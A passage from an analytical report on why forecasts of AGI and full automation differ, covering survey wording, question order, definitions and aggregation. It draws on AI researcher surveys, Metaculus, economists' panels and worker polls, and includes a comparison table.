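The size of the gap also depends on how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50% as the group's date. This can exaggerate a difference of opinion. Suppose 48% of researchers are sure something will happen in 2045 and the other 52% are sure it will happen in 2120. The average stays at 48% until 2120, so the group's date is 2120. If 4% of the researchers switched from 2120 to 2045, the group's date would be 2045. Real answers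 are more spread out, but wherever the averaged curve is fairly flat, a modest shift in opinion can move the date by decades.

### Why jobs seem further away than tasks

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, and their own data help in judging some of them.

Only researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters, but this could explain the whole gap between the forecasts only if they were very pessimistic. If the chance of machines doing every task rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, it is about 30% in 2037. Researchers put the chance of full automation of occupations by 2037 at only 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to think it had about a two-in-three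 chance of stopping progress within 14 years.

Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". If so, you would expect plumbers and roofers to be prominent when researchers named a job that would be among the last to go. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts came next. (These are AI researchers, who may simply have named work they know well.)

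The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. Those asked about every task did not get these questions first. Having a hard example in mind may make people more cautious.

Another result in the survey hints at this. Some respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Their 50% date was 27 years away, compared with only 24 years for *every* task. Different groups answered these questions too, but one task can't reasonably take longer than all of them. "Every task" seems too abstract to bring the hardest tasks to mind. A future survey could check this by giving the list of occupations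 to half the people who get the question about tasks.

Researchers may also have answered a question about adoption, although they were instructed not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake. It describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", when the survey question was only about what was feasible. Language models wrote most of the review's first drafts and people checked them, so it is weak evidence of how a researcher would read the question. Still, the mistake remained after several rounds of checking in a document partly about definitions.

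Jobs also change, which could make full automation seem always out of reach. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of measuring AI by the share of open requests on software projects that it can handle. As soon as AI can handle a request, somebody uses it to do so. Only the requests it can't handle stay open, so its score stays near zero however good it gets. Somebody picturing the occupations of 2080 might similarly picture whatever machines still can't do. People may think about the question this way, but it isn't a good reason for the two dates to differ, since machines that could do every task could also do the new jobs.

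My best reading of these possibilities would put most weight on the hard examples and on adoption, but the surveys can't separate them.

### Forecasts under other definitions

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things a forecaster might predict: that a capable system exists somewhere, that people use it widely, or that it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

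On Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The 2033 date is much earlier than the survey dates, perhaps partly because a forecasting site must use specific, verifiable criteria. Nobody could check whether machines can do every task, and the criteria that can be checked are usually easier to meet than the broad idea they stand for. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes dates on such sites too early as forecasts of AGI in the broader sense. Metaculus also has "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI, so a Metaculus date is incomplete without its criteria.

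The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, has used a different standard that requires AI to at least match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Meeting it is harder than matching a typical worker but easier than beating people at every task, because it leaves out physical work.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2026 he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. He forecasts adoption separately, using the "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of these jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

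Some of his readers took the first forecast to be about unemployment anyway. One argued that if Alexander were right, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered him a bet at three to one. But Alexander could lose that bet even if the AI arrived on time, because employers might not have started using it yet. Another reader multiplied the two 25% chances and got about a 6% chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. This calculation assumes the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but it is much closer to what Alexander claimed.

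Economists make a similar distinction between what AI can do and what happens to jobs. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists by the Forecasting Research Institute and others. On average, they gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected labour force participation, the share of working-age Americans who have a job or want one, to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%. Under this forecast, AI would satisfy many capability-based definitions of AGI, but not one that requires most people to lose their jobs.

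The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a rapid scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario, and the institute later corrected it. The expected share of the panel can differ from the chance of the scenario, because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid.

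In a more recent poll, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about AGI, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years.

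| Definition | Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 | Has to be feasible |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by 2098 | Has to be feasible |
| AGI, by Metaculus's criteria | Metaculus users, early 2026 | Median of about 2033 | Has to meet the site's specific criteria |
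| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander, 2026 | 25% chance by 2027 | Has to exist, even if few employers use it |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander, 2026 | 50% chance within ten years of the row above | Employers have to use it |
| AI does years of research in days | 69 economists | 14% chance by 2030 | One of several scenarios |
| AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 22% think it exists, and 66% expect it within five years or think it exists | Includes tasks it wasn't trained for |

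The table does not isolate the effect of the definition, because its rows also differ in who answered, when and how. Alexander is one person, while Metaculus users chose to spend their time forecasting. The researchers in the first two rows answered before most of the models in this report existed. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the survey looked for participants. Only the comparison between the first two rows keeps most of these factors the same.

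### Does a new definition double the wait?

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can "easily double or triple your median forecast". Suppose one milestone comes six years after another. Choosing the later one triples the wait if the earlier one is three years away, but lengthens it by only 12% if the earlier one is 50 years away.

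Her own forecasts fit the claim. She forecasts about two years to adequacy, her easiest milestone for AI research, and about five to supremacy, her hardest. She forecasts ten years to self-sufficient AI.

In the surveys of AI researchers, the effect is larger than Cotra claims. The forecast wait until AI can do every occupation is about four times the wait until it can do every task, even though the forecasts stretch over decades. But her claim is about one person changing definitions, and someone who saw both questions together would probably notice that they were nearly the same and give closer answers.

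Changing how a question is asked can double a forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half their participants for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked how likely the event was to happen by each date. On the question about every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. People whose AGI forecasts differ by a factor of two may therefore not disagree about anything, including the definition.

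A definition that is harder to meet moves the forecast date a lot, but a different one that people think is about as hard may not move it at all. When Cybernews asked the same 103 researchers about AI that can improve itself with little human help, 48% thought it already existed or would within two years, compared with 47% for AGI. But only 6% thought superintelligence, which would far outperform the best human experts across many fields, already existed, compared with 22% for AGI.

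*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, compares expectations about an output and a job. It found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half.

These figures are shares of people, not dates, so they can't show whether the wait doubles. They do suggest that most workers would give a much later date for a machine that could do their job than for one that could win a Nobel Prize. Perhaps people know the awkward parts of their own work, such as the customer who will only deal with one person, but know very little about what goes into a great discovery. That would fit the idea that hard examples push forecasts later. But the workers may also be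 right, because an AI could make a brilliant discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do a roofer's work.

Forecasts differ even among people who use the same definition. In the same survey, Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as other adults to expect the Nobel-level discovery, though both groups answered the same question. Staff may know more about what is coming, or they may be too optimistic about their own company's products. Cotra and Lee agree on what self-sufficient AI means, but their forecasts differ by about 40 years.

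Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. They also cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, though there is very little room for argument about what counts as solving such a problem.
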